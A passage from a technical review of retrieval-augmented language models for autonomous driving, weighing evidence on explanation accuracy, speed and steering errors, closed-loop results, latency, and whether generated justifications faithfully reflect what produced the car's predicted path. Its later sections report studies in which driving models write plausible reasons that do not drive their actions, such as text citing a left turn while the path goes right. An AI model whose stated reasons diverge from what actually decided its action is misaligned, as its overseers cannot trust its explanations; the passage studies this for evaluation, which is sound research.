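In discussing the case, Yuan and colleagues don't say which scenes the system had retrieved, so we can't tell whether the stop sign came from an example or from training. This would be easy to check by looking at the two examples and, if one mentioned a stop sign, running the clip again without that example.

To find out whether retrieval makes explanations more accurate, a researcher would have to count both the errors it corrects and the errors it introduces. Suppose the model gives a false reason in 20 of 100 clips without examples. If retrieval corrects 12 of these and introduces 5 new errors, the model gives 13 false reasons. The overall error rate has improved, but it doesn't show that retrieval made 5 explanations false. These may be harder to catch, since each one comes with a past scene that seems to support it.

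A detector could check some of these statements. SafeAuto already runs one for traffic lights and signs, but Zhang and colleagues use it to improve the search and to check the proposed action against traffic rules, not to check the justification. If they did, it would catch a justification that cites a stop sign that isn't there, as long as the detector was right, but it couldn't check a reason such as "because the driver ahead is hesitating".

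A system can also retrieve written guidelines instead of past scenes. *SafeDriveRAG* (2025) gives language models traffic-safety guidelines from the internet, and reports gains of 4.73% on questions about accidents and 8.79% on questions about unusual situations. Unlike a past scene of one particular street, a guideline about stop signs applies to any road that has one. But these tests measured answers to safety questions, so they don't show whether guidelines would stop a system from inventing reasons for its own actions.

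### Answers that do not depend on the image

The invented stop sign is one example of a wider problem. Language models can answer many driving questions from general knowledge, and the answers sound as if they were based on the actual scene.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a test called DriveBench to measure this. They gave 12 models driving questions with clean images, completely black images, and images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or camera failure. GPT-3.5 scored the answers out of 100. People also answered some of the same questions, but not with black images.

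| Who answered, and the task | Clean images | Degraded images | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, suggesting safe actions | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, predicting the car's behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, predicting what other road users will do | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |
| People, predicting the car's behaviour | 69.5 | 54.1 | not tested |

GPT-4o suggested actions almost as well with no view of the road as with one, and it predicted the car's behaviour slightly better without the view. People did much worse when the images were poor, as one would expect if they rely on them. Qwen2-VL's performance also fell sharply on its task, so the problem varies with the model and the question.

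Some of GPT-4o's success comes from clues in the questions, which often include the camera and an object's position in the image. A model can guess from these how the object is moving. General advice such as "maintain a safe distance" is also acceptable in most scenes. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the dataset they started from because "going straight" was the answer to 78.6% of its multiple-choice questions about the car's movement.

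When the question mentioned that the image was damaged, many models became less accurate, and some replied that they couldn't tell. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can detect a bad image but don't usually mention it unless prompted. They also found that training on driving data can raise BLEU and similar scores by teaching a model the expected format. This matters for RAG-Driver because both its training and its examples teach format.

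LingoQA contains a similar experiment with a model from the same family as RAG-Driver's. Marcu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on their driving questions without any images. It scored 51.0 on CIDEr, compared with 65.6 for their model that was given the video. Lingo-Judge classified 38.8% of its answers as correct, compared with 60.8% for the model with video. The model without images therefore kept 78% of the other model's CIDEr score but only 64% of its correct answers, so CIDEr understated how much worse the answers were without images.

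RAG-Driver receives even more information besides the present video. A motion record that shows the car slowing and two examples about stopped traffic would be enough for a good guess. Yuan and colleagues don't report a test of how good such guesses are, but they could run one by retrieving examples as usual and then replacing the present video in the prompt with black frames. If the justification score stayed close to 109.1, most of it would not depend on the model having that video.

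Newer models seem to depend more on the image, at least for some questions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, with glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. Accuracy hardly changed on questions from French driving-theory tests. On questions about counting and identifying objects, glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, and a partly blocked lens reduced Alpamayo's from 50.0% to 43.6%. These drops suggest that the models were using the image, but without a black-image test we can't say how many answers they could have guessed.

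Mammen and colleagues also measured how often a model is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On the object questions, glare lowered this figure from 64.7% to 52.1% for LLaVA-OneVision. For DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, it fell from 61.6% to 54.9%, even though accuracy rose by a point. A developer couldn't rely on confidence like this to decide when the car should withhold an explanation, and withholding one would be most useful in bad visibility. Retrieved examples might make the problem worse, because their text stays clear however poor the camera image is, but Mammen and colleagues didn't test a system with retrieval.

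### Ratings by people and by other models

Researchers collected human ratings of driving explanations before systems used retrieval to produce them. Kim and colleagues had judges rate explanations in 2018, and *ADAPT* (2023) describes a more careful procedure. Evaluators first judged whether the model's description of the action matched what the car did. They then saw the model's justification with a human-written description of the action, so that an error in the model's description wouldn't affect their judgment of the reason. Finally, they saw both of the model's sentences together.

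Yuan and colleagues didn't repeat this for RAG-Driver. They judged its sentences with the three text scores and printed examples, so there is no figure for how many of its justifications are true.

Later work on retrieval has only partly filled the gap. For SafeAuto, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort each action explanation into one of 16 types of action, then counted how often the type was right. They report that retrieval raised this accuracy by 30% on BDD-X. This comes closer to measuring truth than CIDEr does, because "slows down" and "reduces its speed" count as the same action. But it covers only what the car did, and retrieval could improve a system's action explanations without improving the reasons it gives.

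*RAG-SafeAdapt* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines retrieval with formal rules for keeping a safe distance. In the abstract, they claim better explainability on BDD-X and on a set of driving questions, and a collision rate of 0.35%. The collision rate doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate, because a car can avoid every collision while giving false reasons for its manoeuvres. The abstract includes no human ratings of the explanations to support the claim of better explainability.

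*Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) still lists ADAPT's BLEU and CIDEr text scores for comparison. Two of its prompts also specify the answer format "The car takes (action) because (reasoning)", which is sensible for a test that depends on wording but doesn't make the reason true.

Two people could watch all 58 London clips in an afternoon and mark the justifications generated with and without retrieved examples as true or false. So few clips would give an imprecise estimate. If 35 of the 58 justifications were true, the rate would be 60%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. Rating 500 of the BDD-X test clips would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

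## Whether retrieved scenes improve control

Control predictions are easier to score than explanations because the recording contains the speed and course that the human driver chose. But a good score doesn't show that the retrieved scenes helped. A system can often predict speed and course fairly well from the car's recent motion alone, and some retrieval systems also include other changes that improve the driving.

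### RAG-Driver's speeds and turning angles

Yuan and colleagues measured the error with *root mean square error* (RMSE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{y}_i - y_i\right)^2}$$

$\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted speed or course for clip $i$, $y_i$ is the recorded value and $N$ is the number of test clips. Squaring makes one large error count for more than many small ones with the same total.

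| System | Speed error (m/s) | Course error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 2.68 | 5.87 |
| DriveGPT4 | 1.09 | 4.57 |
| RAG-Driver without examples | 0.67 | 5.61 |
| RAG-Driver with one example | 0.75 | 4.15 |
| RAG-Driver with two examples | 0.69 | 4.48 |

RAG-Driver has lower errors than DriveGPT4, and Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the retrieved examples improve control. Their ablation contradicts this for speed, because the version without examples did slightly better than the full system. Examples seem to help with course, but adding the second one made course worse and speed better.

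A handful of clips can produce differences of this size. RAG-Driver's speed was within 5 metres per second of the recording in 99.81% of the 2,123 test clips and within 10 in 99.91%. Four clips therefore had an error above 5, two of them above 10, and these four make up at least about a quarter of the total squared error. A single clip with an error of 7.6 metres per second would account for the difference between 0.67 and 0.69. For course, missing a 60-degree turn adds 3,600 to the total squared error, so seven missed turns would account for the improvement from 5.61 to 4.48.

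The averages also do not show how the errors are distributed. DriveGPT4 was within 0.1 metres per second of the true speed in 56.9% of clips, against 51.1% for RAG-Driver. But RAG-Driver was within 0.5 metres per second in 85.5% of clips, against 77.8% for DriveGPT4, so it made fewer large errors.

The possible copying error in the figure of 5.61 is not the only reason to doubt the gain in course accuracy. For SafeAuto, Zhang and colleagues trained a model without retrieval, using the same language model and RAG-Driver's processed data. Its course error was 4.18 degrees, lower than RAG-Driver's with two examples, and its speed error was 0.76.

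### What the car's own motion gives away

Researchers call the car's own speed, acceleration and recent path its *ego status*. RAG-Driver's prompt includes this information, and Yuan and colleagues note that DriveGPT4 also uses past control signals. ADAPT works from video, which probably explains much of its higher speed error.

A predictor can do well with past speeds and no camera. In a prompt for SafeAuto, Zhang and colleagues print the speeds from three driving records, in which the car stops, slows down and speeds up. The table shows two ways to predict the seventh speed in each record from the first six. One repeats the sixth speed. The other adds the change between the fifth and sixth speeds to the sixth.

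| Record | Fifth and sixth speeds | True seventh speed | Error if the speed repeats | Error if the change repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 2.24, 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Slowing | 3.67, 2.76 | 3.00 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Speeding up | 10.44, 12.22 | 14.45 | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| RMSE | | | 1.38 | 0.72 |

The second method, repeating the last change in speed, needs one subtraction and one addition. Its error of 0.72 metres per second is close to RAG-Driver's 0.69, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.72 comes from three records chosen to illustrate clear manoeuvres, which are not a fair sample of BDD-X. Both methods would do better on a steady drive and much worse in a sudden stop. In the prompt that Yuan and colleagues print, the last speed is 10.35 and the expected answer is 2.42, so repeating the speed gives an error of 7.93 and repeating the change gives 7.13.

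The video and the examples could matter in clips like that one, but we can learn little about such clips from an average over thousands of ordinary ones. Yuan and colleagues don't report the error of a predictor without camera input on the same 2,123 clips, or a separate score for clips in which the speed changes abruptly. Both would make RAG-Driver's score easier to interpret.

Other researchers had already found this problem in tests on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded city drives. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion, or ego status, without using images. AD-MLP did about as well as planners that use cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) found that planners given ego status relied mainly on it and made little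 use of camera images, partly because most nuScenes scenes are simple.

The weakness shows in closed-loop driving. Zhao and colleagues list AD-MLP's success rate as zero on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short, difficult routes in the CARLA simulator. A planner that continues its recent motion cannot detect that a traffic light has changed.

### SafeAuto's three additions

SafeAuto is the most informative follow-up to RAG-Driver because Zhang and colleagues tested several parts of it separately. It adds a different retriever, a training objective for numbers and a check against traffic rules.

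The retriever combines video, the motion record and 20 yes-or-no facts called *environmental predicates*. Twelve of the facts concern traffic lights and signs, such as a red light or a stop sign. An object detector, YOLOv8, finds these in the last of the eight video frames. The other eight facts describe the car's recent motion, such as slowing or turning left, and GPT-4o derives them from the motion record. Small networks turn each kind of input into an embedding, and the system adds the three with weights of 0.4 for video, 0.4 for motion and 0.2 for the facts. A final network turns the sum into the embedding used for the search.

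Zhang and colleagues train the scene embeddings by comparing each scene with the others in a batch of 2,048. They use a separate language model to measure how similar the scenes' human-written descriptions are, and train the embeddings to show the same pattern. Suppose scene A's description has a similarity of 0.9 to B's and 0.3 to C's. Dividing these by a *temperature* of 0.5 gives 1.8 and 0.6, which softmax converts to shares of 77% and 23%. Without the division, the shares would be 65% and 35%, so the temperature makes training concentrate on the closest matches. Comparing descriptions by meaning should also depend less on exact wording than TF-IDF does.

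The new training objective addresses the problem that ordinary training treats every wrong digit alike:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_i \,\|\, D_i\right)$$

$P_i$ is the model's set of probabilities for the ten possible digits at position $i$, $D_i$ is the target set, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ. Ordinary training puts all the target probability on the correct digit. With Zhang and colleagues' setting, the target for a middle digit such as 2 puts about 0.85 on 2 and 0.08 each on 1 and 3. The weight $w_i$ decreases from left to right. As the paper describes it, each digit counts about 0.85 times as much as the one before, so the final 0 in 12.460 counts about half as much as the initial 1.

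This makes training on digits more like training on quantities, but not identical. If the true speed is 20.000 metres per second, a prediction of 19.999 is off by only 0.001, yet four of its digits are 9 where the target has 0. A prediction of 21.000 is off by a full metre per second, but only one digit is wrong, and only by one. The objective therefore penalises the better prediction more. Even so, it reduced the average speed error from 0.76 to 0.63 metres per second.

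The third addition checks the proposed action with a *Markov logic network*, a set of logical rules that each have a weight. It gives a combination of facts and actions $X$ the probability

$$P(X) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_f w_f\,\phi_f(X)\right)$$

where $\phi_f(X)$ is 1 if rule $f$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, $w_f$ is the rule's weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that one rule has a weight of 3 and forbids accelerating at a red light. Another has a weight of 2 and tells the system to accept the language model's suggestion. If the light is red and the model suggests accelerating, accelerating satisfies only the rule with weight 2, and stopping satisfies only the rule with weight 3. The probability of stopping is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 73%, so the check overrules the model. If the detector misses the light, the red-light rule no longer favours either action, and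 the probability of accelerating is 88%.

When the check conflicts with the model's answer, the system adds an instruction such as "The ego vehicle should stop" to the question and queries the model again. Zhang and colleagues took the traffic rules from the California Driver Handbook, used GPT-4o to translate them into logic, and learned the weights from real and simulated data.

The rules for BDD-X are narrower than this description suggests. Of the 35, only ten concern traffic lights and signs. Sixteen favour whatever action the language model proposed, and nine relate the action to the car's recent motion. None covers pedestrians or other vehicles, so the check can't flag driving into a queue. The red-light rule forbids accelerating, passing on the left and yielding, but it doesn't require the car to stop. If the car is approaching a red light at a steady speed, a proposal to keep going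 satisfies the rule.

The next table shows what the parts contributed on BDD-X. "Correct action" is the share of action explanations that GPT-4o sorted into the right type, and "rule violations" is the share of proposed actions that broke a traffic rule.

| Version | Correct action | Action CIDEr | Justification CIDEr | Speed error (m/s) | Course error (degrees) | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
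| Base model | 61.75% | 221.5 | 85.4 | 0.76 | 4.18 | 11.64% |
| With number training | 61.94% | 231.4 | 84.2 | 0.63 | 3.89 | 8.44% |
| With number training and rule check | 62.97% | 232.2 | 84.5 | 0.64 | 3.89 | not reported |
| With number training and retrieval | 91.00% | 334.8 | 95.5 | 0.65 | 3.85 | 5.90% |
| With all three | 92.18% | 337.4 | 96.0 | 0.65 | 3.85 | 4.50% |

Retrieval greatly improved the description of what the car was doing but had almost no effect on the predicted numbers. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the numbers and credit the new training objective with most of the improvement. The model writes the action description before the speed. If the speed depended heavily on that description, correcting it in about 29 of every 100 clips should have reduced the speed error, but the error rose slightly. The predicted speed probably depends mostly on the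 motion record.

The rule check reduced violations by another 1.4 percentage points, or about 30 clips, without changing either average error. Violations can remain because the check weighs each traffic rule against the other rules, including the one that favours the model's suggestion.

Retrieval also improved justifications less in SafeAuto, which had a stronger base model, than in RAG-Driver. SafeAuto's base model scored 85.4 without examples, and retrieval added about 11 points. RAG-Driver's scored 58.9, and retrieval added 50.

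Retrieval didn't help when Zhang and colleagues left out the 20 facts and searched with only video and motion, the same inputs RAG-Driver uses. With two examples, the justification score was 73.7, below the base model's, and 59.9% of actions were correct. This conflicts with the large gain in RAG-Driver. The retrievers had different training objectives, so the comparison isn't an exact replication, but the result suggests that searching by video and motion doesn't reliably help.

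The size of the gain from adding the facts is surprising, because the system derives all 20 from video and motion data that the search already had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no facts contain less noise. That is plausible for a traffic light that fills only a few pixels, but an effect this large needs an independent check.

The pattern is similar on the other dataset, DriveLM, which contains multiple-choice questions about driving behaviour and asks for the car's path over the next three seconds. The full system answered 74.6% of the behaviour questions correctly, compared with 60.6% for the base model. Its predicted path was on average 0.84 metres from the human driver's, 44.4% closer than an earlier system, DriveLM-Agent. But the base model had already achieved 0.86 metres, so the three additions account for only 0.02 metres of that improvement. All of these tests were open-loop.

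### Starting from a retrieved trajectory

An example in words may be a poor way to improve a trajectory. RealDrive, the diffusion planner of Ding and colleagues, uses the retrieved driver's path directly. It adds noise to the path, then removes the noise in steps while adjusting the path to the present scene. At each step, the planner mixes information from the two scenes, and the retrieved scene's share is

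$$\lambda = \frac{h^n}{h^n + (1-h)^m}$$

where $h$ falls from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last, and $n$ and $m$ control how quickly the share changes. With $n = m = 2$, the retrieved scene has a share of 100% at the start, 90% when $h$ is 0.75, 50% halfway through and 10% when $h$ is 0.25. By the last step its share is zero. The old path therefore shapes the general plan, and the present scene determines the final corrections. RAG-Driver has no such schedule, so the old example stays in the prompt until the model finishes its answer.

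Ding and colleagues also train their retriever on the planning task to look for scenes that call for similar driving. They exclude segments of the same recorded scene from the search to prevent data leakage. They report 40% fewer collisions with retrieval on the Waymo Open Motion dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic.

This is better evidence than RAG-Driver's speed error that retrieval can help control, because avoiding a collision requires more than continuing the car's motion. But the evaluation is open-loop, so the other vehicles can't brake or move aside. Two of its other measures count only whichever of the planner's six proposed trajectories is closest to the human driver's. A planner can improve that score by spreading its guesses more widely, without getting better at choosing among them. RealDrive produces no sentences, so its results don't show that a retrieved explanation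 improves driving.

### Retrieval in closed-loop driving

VLADriver-RAG, which uses graphs of vehicles and lanes to search for similar scenes, was tested in closed loop on Bench2Drive. The benchmark's driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for infractions. Its success rate is the share of routes the car completes without a collision or other critical failure.

| Version of VLADriver-RAG | Driving score | Success rate |
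|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 85.14 | 66.56% |
| Retrieval by image similarity | 86.65 | 67.21% |
| Retrieval by graph similarity | 89.12 | 70.42% |

Graph retrieval raised the success rate by 3.9 percentage points, or eight to nine routes out of 220. If each version drove every route once, the 95% margin of error for a single success rate would be about six points. Comparing versions on the same routes is somewhat more precise, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated runs. The gain is plausible but not yet firmly established. The visual search scored between the other two versions, as their argument predicts.

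Part of the gain may come from a graph of the current scene, which the system gives its planner along with the retrieved scenes. Without that graph, the driving score was 88.23, still about three points above the version without retrieval. Changing the order in which Zhao and colleagues trained the system's parts moved the score by 2.4 points, only somewhat less than the effect of retrieval.

It is also unclear what the planner learns from a stored scene. Zhao and colleagues call the stored scenes expert demonstrations, but define each one by its road users, the relations between them and their physical states, without the path the expert took next. The planner might infer a suitable action from these states, or the stored scenes might help it interpret the current one.

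VLADriver-RAG outputs a path and a set of speeds, and the paper describes no text output. Its planner is structured like a language model but has only 50 million weights, which Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch. The system's better driving is therefore evidence that retrieval helps planning, but it does not show whether the system could explain its actions.

CPW-Drive writes out its reasoning before it chooses an action. Bi and colleagues drew ten value principles, such as moderation and empathy, from 131 Confucian texts. They had a language model apply the principles to driving scenes, and people reviewed the results. Each of the 135 stored cases contains a scene, the relevant principles, reasoning and an action, so the full system adds driving advice as well as retrieval.

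Bi and colleagues tested these separately on a simulated motorway. In each run, the system made 30 decisions, one per simulated second, and a run counted as a success if there was no collision. They ran ten rounds of 20 runs. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation between rounds.

| Version of CPW-Drive | Four lanes, lightest traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, densest traffic |
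|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 84.0 ± 4.6% | 70.0 ± 5.8% | 57.0 ± 6.7% |
| Text search | 84.5 ± 6.0% | 74.5 ± 5.5% | 61.0 ± 7.7% |
| Search by positions and speeds, no principles | 85.5 ± 5.0% | 77.0 ± 6.3% | 67.0 ± 5.9% |
| Principles in the prompt, no retrieval | 92.0 ± 4.8% | 82.0 ± 5.4% | 69.5 ± 6.4% |
| Full system | 93.0 ± 5.4% | 86.0 ± 7.0% | 72.0 ± 6.3% |

The fairest test of retrieval alone compares no retrieval with the search by positions and speeds, without principles. Retrieval gains 1.5, 7.0 and 10.0 percentage points, from the lightest traffic to the densest. Each result is an average over ten rounds, so we divide its standard deviation by the square root of ten. The ten-point gain in the densest traffic then has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in the lightest traffic is smaller than its standard error.

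The true uncertainty may be larger. If each run succeeds independently with a probability of 57%, the success rate should vary by about 11 points between rounds of 20, but the reported figure is 6.7, possibly because the rounds reused some of the same traffic situations. Treating all 200 runs as independent gives the ten-point gain a standard error of 4.8 points. That gain would still probably be real, but the seven-point gain in the middle setting would be much less certain. Text search looks weaker on either calculation, since its gains of 0.5, 4.5 and 4.0 points are all less than two standard errors.

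Retrieval without principles also made the car faster in the densest traffic. The efficiency score, which compares the car's speed with that of surrounding vehicles, rose from 8.48 to 9.08 out of 10, so the system didn't avoid collisions simply by driving slowly. This is the best evidence among these systems that examples can improve a language model's decisions.

However, advice in the prompt raised success rates more than the examples did. A prompt that named the ten principles, without retrieval, gave success rates of 92.0, 82.0 and 69.5%. Adding retrieved cases raised these by 1.0, 4.0 and 2.5 points, none clearly more than chance. Bi and colleagues argue that concrete cases keep the model from becoming too cautious, and they report that the version with principles alone drove less efficiently. Retrieval with plain instructions to drive conservatively matched the full system in the lightest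 traffic, at 93.0%, but fell to 55.0% in the densest, so general caution doesn't account for the full system's results.

Bi and colleagues also ran DiLu, which retrieves past cases by text, with the same language model as CPW-Drive. Its success rates were 75.0, 59.0 and 47.0%, all lower than those of CPW-Drive without retrieval. The two systems use different prompts, so comparing them as wholes can't isolate the effect of retrieval or show that DiLu's examples did harm.

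The effects of memory size and the number of examples are easier to study within one system. In the densest traffic, Bi and colleagues compared memories of 50, 90 and 135 cases and prompts with one, three or five examples. More cases and more examples generally helped, but three and five examples gave similar results by the end of the run. This comparison used only 30 traffic situations. All of these tests gave the system the exact position and speed of every vehicle, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors.

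### How long a decision takes

CPW-Drive took an average of 20.06 seconds per decision, and one decision in twenty took more than about 41 seconds. DiLu averaged 14.81 seconds. The simulator pauses for each answer, so a run of 30 simulated seconds takes CPW-Drive about ten minutes, but real traffic would keep moving. In one scene that Bi and colleagues print, the car is travelling at 21.68 metres per second with another vehicle 42.73 metres ahead. At that speed it would travel 435 metres during an average decision, so the decision would be based on outdated traffic positions.

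The search causes almost none of this delay. For CPW-Drive, the language model's average time and the total time are the same to two decimal places. DiLu spent 1.26 seconds outside the language model. Bi and colleagues accessed their model over the internet, so a smaller model in the car might be faster, but it would still have to read the examples and write its reasoning before acting.

RAG-Driver takes four seconds on a data-centre processor, which is also too slow for control. SafeAuto adds calls to GPT-4o, one to describe the car's recent motion for the search and another to classify the proposed action for the rule check. If the action fails the check, SafeAuto's model has to answer again. Zhang and colleagues don't report how long this takes, but a car that depends on GPT-4o calls would need a fast, unbroken connection.

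VLADriver-RAG and RealDrive are better candidates for driving because they produce trajectories without writing sentences first. Zhao and colleagues say closed-loop control has to respond within milliseconds, and they found that a larger memory improved driving but slowed retrieval. They don't give a total time per decision, and they ran their experiments on a server with two data-centre processors, so their results don't show whether the system would be fast enough in a car.

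With current delays, a developer who wants both driving and explanations could use a fast planner to control the car and a slower model to explain its actions. The slower model could still use similar past scenes, but the car would already have acted by the time it produced an explanation.

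## Whether the explanation reflects what decided the action

If a fast planner drives the car and a slower model explains the car's actions afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced those actions. It may be accurate, but it is a rationalisation in Kim and colleagues' sense. RAG-Driver generates its explanation before it predicts the car's motion, so researchers can test whether the explanation influences the prediction.

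### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

An explanation is faithful if the reason it states helped to produce the action, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) adds a third property, calling written reasoning *functional* if it improves the model's performance, whether or not it reflects how the model chose its action.

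Reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. If writing any sentence first makes a model's speed predictions more accurate, because the extra tokens give it more computation, its reasoning is functional but not faithful. A model might also mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, write "because a pedestrian is crossing", and brake because of what it wrote. That explanation is faithful, even though it is false and the braking was a mistake.

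Driving scores, passengers' ratings and checks against the video therefore don't measure faithfulness. Testing it directly requires changing the stated reason and checking whether the action changes with it.

### Consistency and causal influence

Foutter and colleagues give a formal definition for a model that works in stages. From the camera images and the car's own motion, $o$, the model writes a scene description $z_1$, then a justification $z_2$, then a *meta-action* $z_3$, which is a short label such as "yield, keep lane". Finally it outputs a path $a$. In the ideal case, each stage depends only on the one before:

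$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

The images can then affect the path only through the text, which makes the text a *causal mediator*. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, whatever the cameras show. Foutter and colleagues call this property *mechanistic faithfulness*.

No practical driving model could meet this standard in full. "Keep lane" leaves out how sharply the lane bends, so the model needs the images again to draw the path. Foutter and colleagues themselves call the assumption strong. A weaker condition is enough for an explanation. Changing the stated reason should change the action correspondingly, even if the images supply the details.

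Because causal influence is hard to measure during training, Foutter and colleagues also define *behavioural* faithfulness, which requires only that the parts of an answer fit together:

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

$R(u,v)$ is 1 if part $v$ is consistent with part $u$ and 0 if it isn't, so a single inconsistency makes the product zero. The five checks compare the images with the scene description, the description with the justification, the justification with the meta-action, and the path with both the meta-action and the justification.

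Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks without being mechanistically faithful. It might choose a path internally and then write text that fits. They also argue that a mechanistically faithful model must pass the checks, but this holds only if the model uses words with their ordinary meaning. If a model always steers right after writing "left", its text strongly influences its path even though the path contradicts the text.

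### Whose action RAG-Driver explains

RAG-Driver is prompted to explain what the car in a recording is doing and why, but a human is driving that car. In the example that Yuan and colleagues print, the human driver stopped for the traffic. The model makes its own prediction afterwards, a speed of 2.42 metres per second for the next frame.

The justification can accurately explain why the driver stopped, but it can't explain a decision by the model to stop, because the model didn't stop the car. It can be faithful only to the model's speed prediction, and only if it helped produce that prediction. The prompt doesn't include a question about why the model predicted a speed of 2.42.

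If RAG-Driver controlled a car, its earlier predictions would have caused the braking it had to explain. But its prompt contains only the video, the motion record and the retrieved examples, with no information about how it made those predictions. It would have to explain its own braking from the recording, as an outside observer would.

### A common source for the sentence and the speed

Yuan and colleagues say they align the texts with control signals "to enable faithful introspective explanation provision". The prompt combines sentences with motion data, and the model learns to answer questions about action, reason and control in one exchange. This training can teach it which sentences usually go with which speeds, but that isn't enough to make the sentences faithful.

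In a hypothetical set of 100 test scenes, the nearest retrieved example shows a queue in 60, and the model copies "because traffic has stopped in front" and predicts a low speed. In the other 40, the example shows an open road, so the model writes that the road is clear and predicts a steady speed. The explanation and the speed agree in all 100 scenes, but if the speed comes directly from the example, reversing every explanation would not change any of the speeds. The video and the motion record could also be common sources of both the explanation and the speed.

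The explanation may not reflect what decided the action, since retrieval improved the sentences that both RAG-Driver and SafeAuto generated without reducing their average speed errors. This evidence is indirect, because something else could have limited the accuracy of the predicted speeds.

Yuan and colleagues evaluate RAG-Driver by comparing wording and measuring control errors, and they report no test of whether changing a sentence in the explanation changes the speed. The four studies below examine driving VLAs that write reasons without looking up past scenes. Their methods could be applied to RAG-Driver, though not their numbers, and some of the models get their information in similar ways.

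### Leaving out the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model with different kinds of information. They built a dataset of about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, and had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning. They gave GPT-4.1 the path the human driver went on to take and required it to explain that path without mentioning that it had this information.

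The table shows planning scores out of 100 and collision rates over three seconds, from a test on 200 scenes of each of 14 types. "History" is the car's past motion, and "current state" is what it is doing now.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
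| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Reasoning and images, no history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Reasoning and images, no history or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Reasoning and images, no history, current state or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Leaving out the reasoning changed the scores by less than a quarter of a point. The difference in collisions, about 11 in 2,800 scenes, is small enough to be due to chance. Removing the motion and route information reduced the open-loop score by 38 points and the closed-loop score by 13. Song and colleagues therefore propose that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and that planning depends mainly on the car's motion and route.

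The model without images gives the most striking result, but that result also makes the test less informative about reasoning. If a model can score 92.54 without images, a sentence about a red light has almost no chance of improving the score. The test also covers only three seconds, and other road users follow their recorded movements even in the closed-loop version. Reasoning might still matter in a scene where the car's previous motion is a poor guide to what it should do next.

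The comparison is also between separately trained models. A model can learn to drive equally well without writing reasons, but this doesn't show that a model trained to write them ignores them. Manalu and colleagues make this criticism and say that the study doesn't directly change one model's reasoning. Song and colleagues do include such a test in the current version of their paper. They replaced the driving decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model go on to generate the path. The scores changed little, to 92.39 in open loop and 92.17 in closed loop. But a model without images scores just as well, so these scores may not be sensitive enough to detect a change in the path.

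In a more revealing test, Song and colleagues reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so that a merge from the left looked like a merge from the right, but kept the images the same. In every output they inspected (they don't say how many), the text still gave a correct reason for the original manoeuvre, such as a left turn, while the path went the other way. In these cases, the text seems to have followed the images, while the path followed the motion history. RAG-Driver's prompt also contains a motion history, so the same mismatch is possible there.

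Song and colleagues also measured the model's attention to earlier tokens as it wrote the path. In the final layer, 27% of attention went to the motion and route information, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. They conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. The 19% share doesn't fit that conclusion very well, although attention can overstate or understate how much an input influenced the output.

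### Editing the sentence before the model draws the path

Manalu and colleagues took four trained models and edited the reasoning that each had written for a scene. They kept the images, motion history and instructions the same, then had the model produce a path from the edited text. They used five kinds of edit:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as full stops
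- inserting a decision taken from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right"
- negating the decision with a fixed template, for example replacing a stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path is clear

Any change to a prompt can shift a model's output slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also made a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

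$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d_T$ is the average distance between the path after edit $T$ and the path from the model's original text. If a contradictory sentence moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. If that moves the path by 3 metres, changing the meaning has 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

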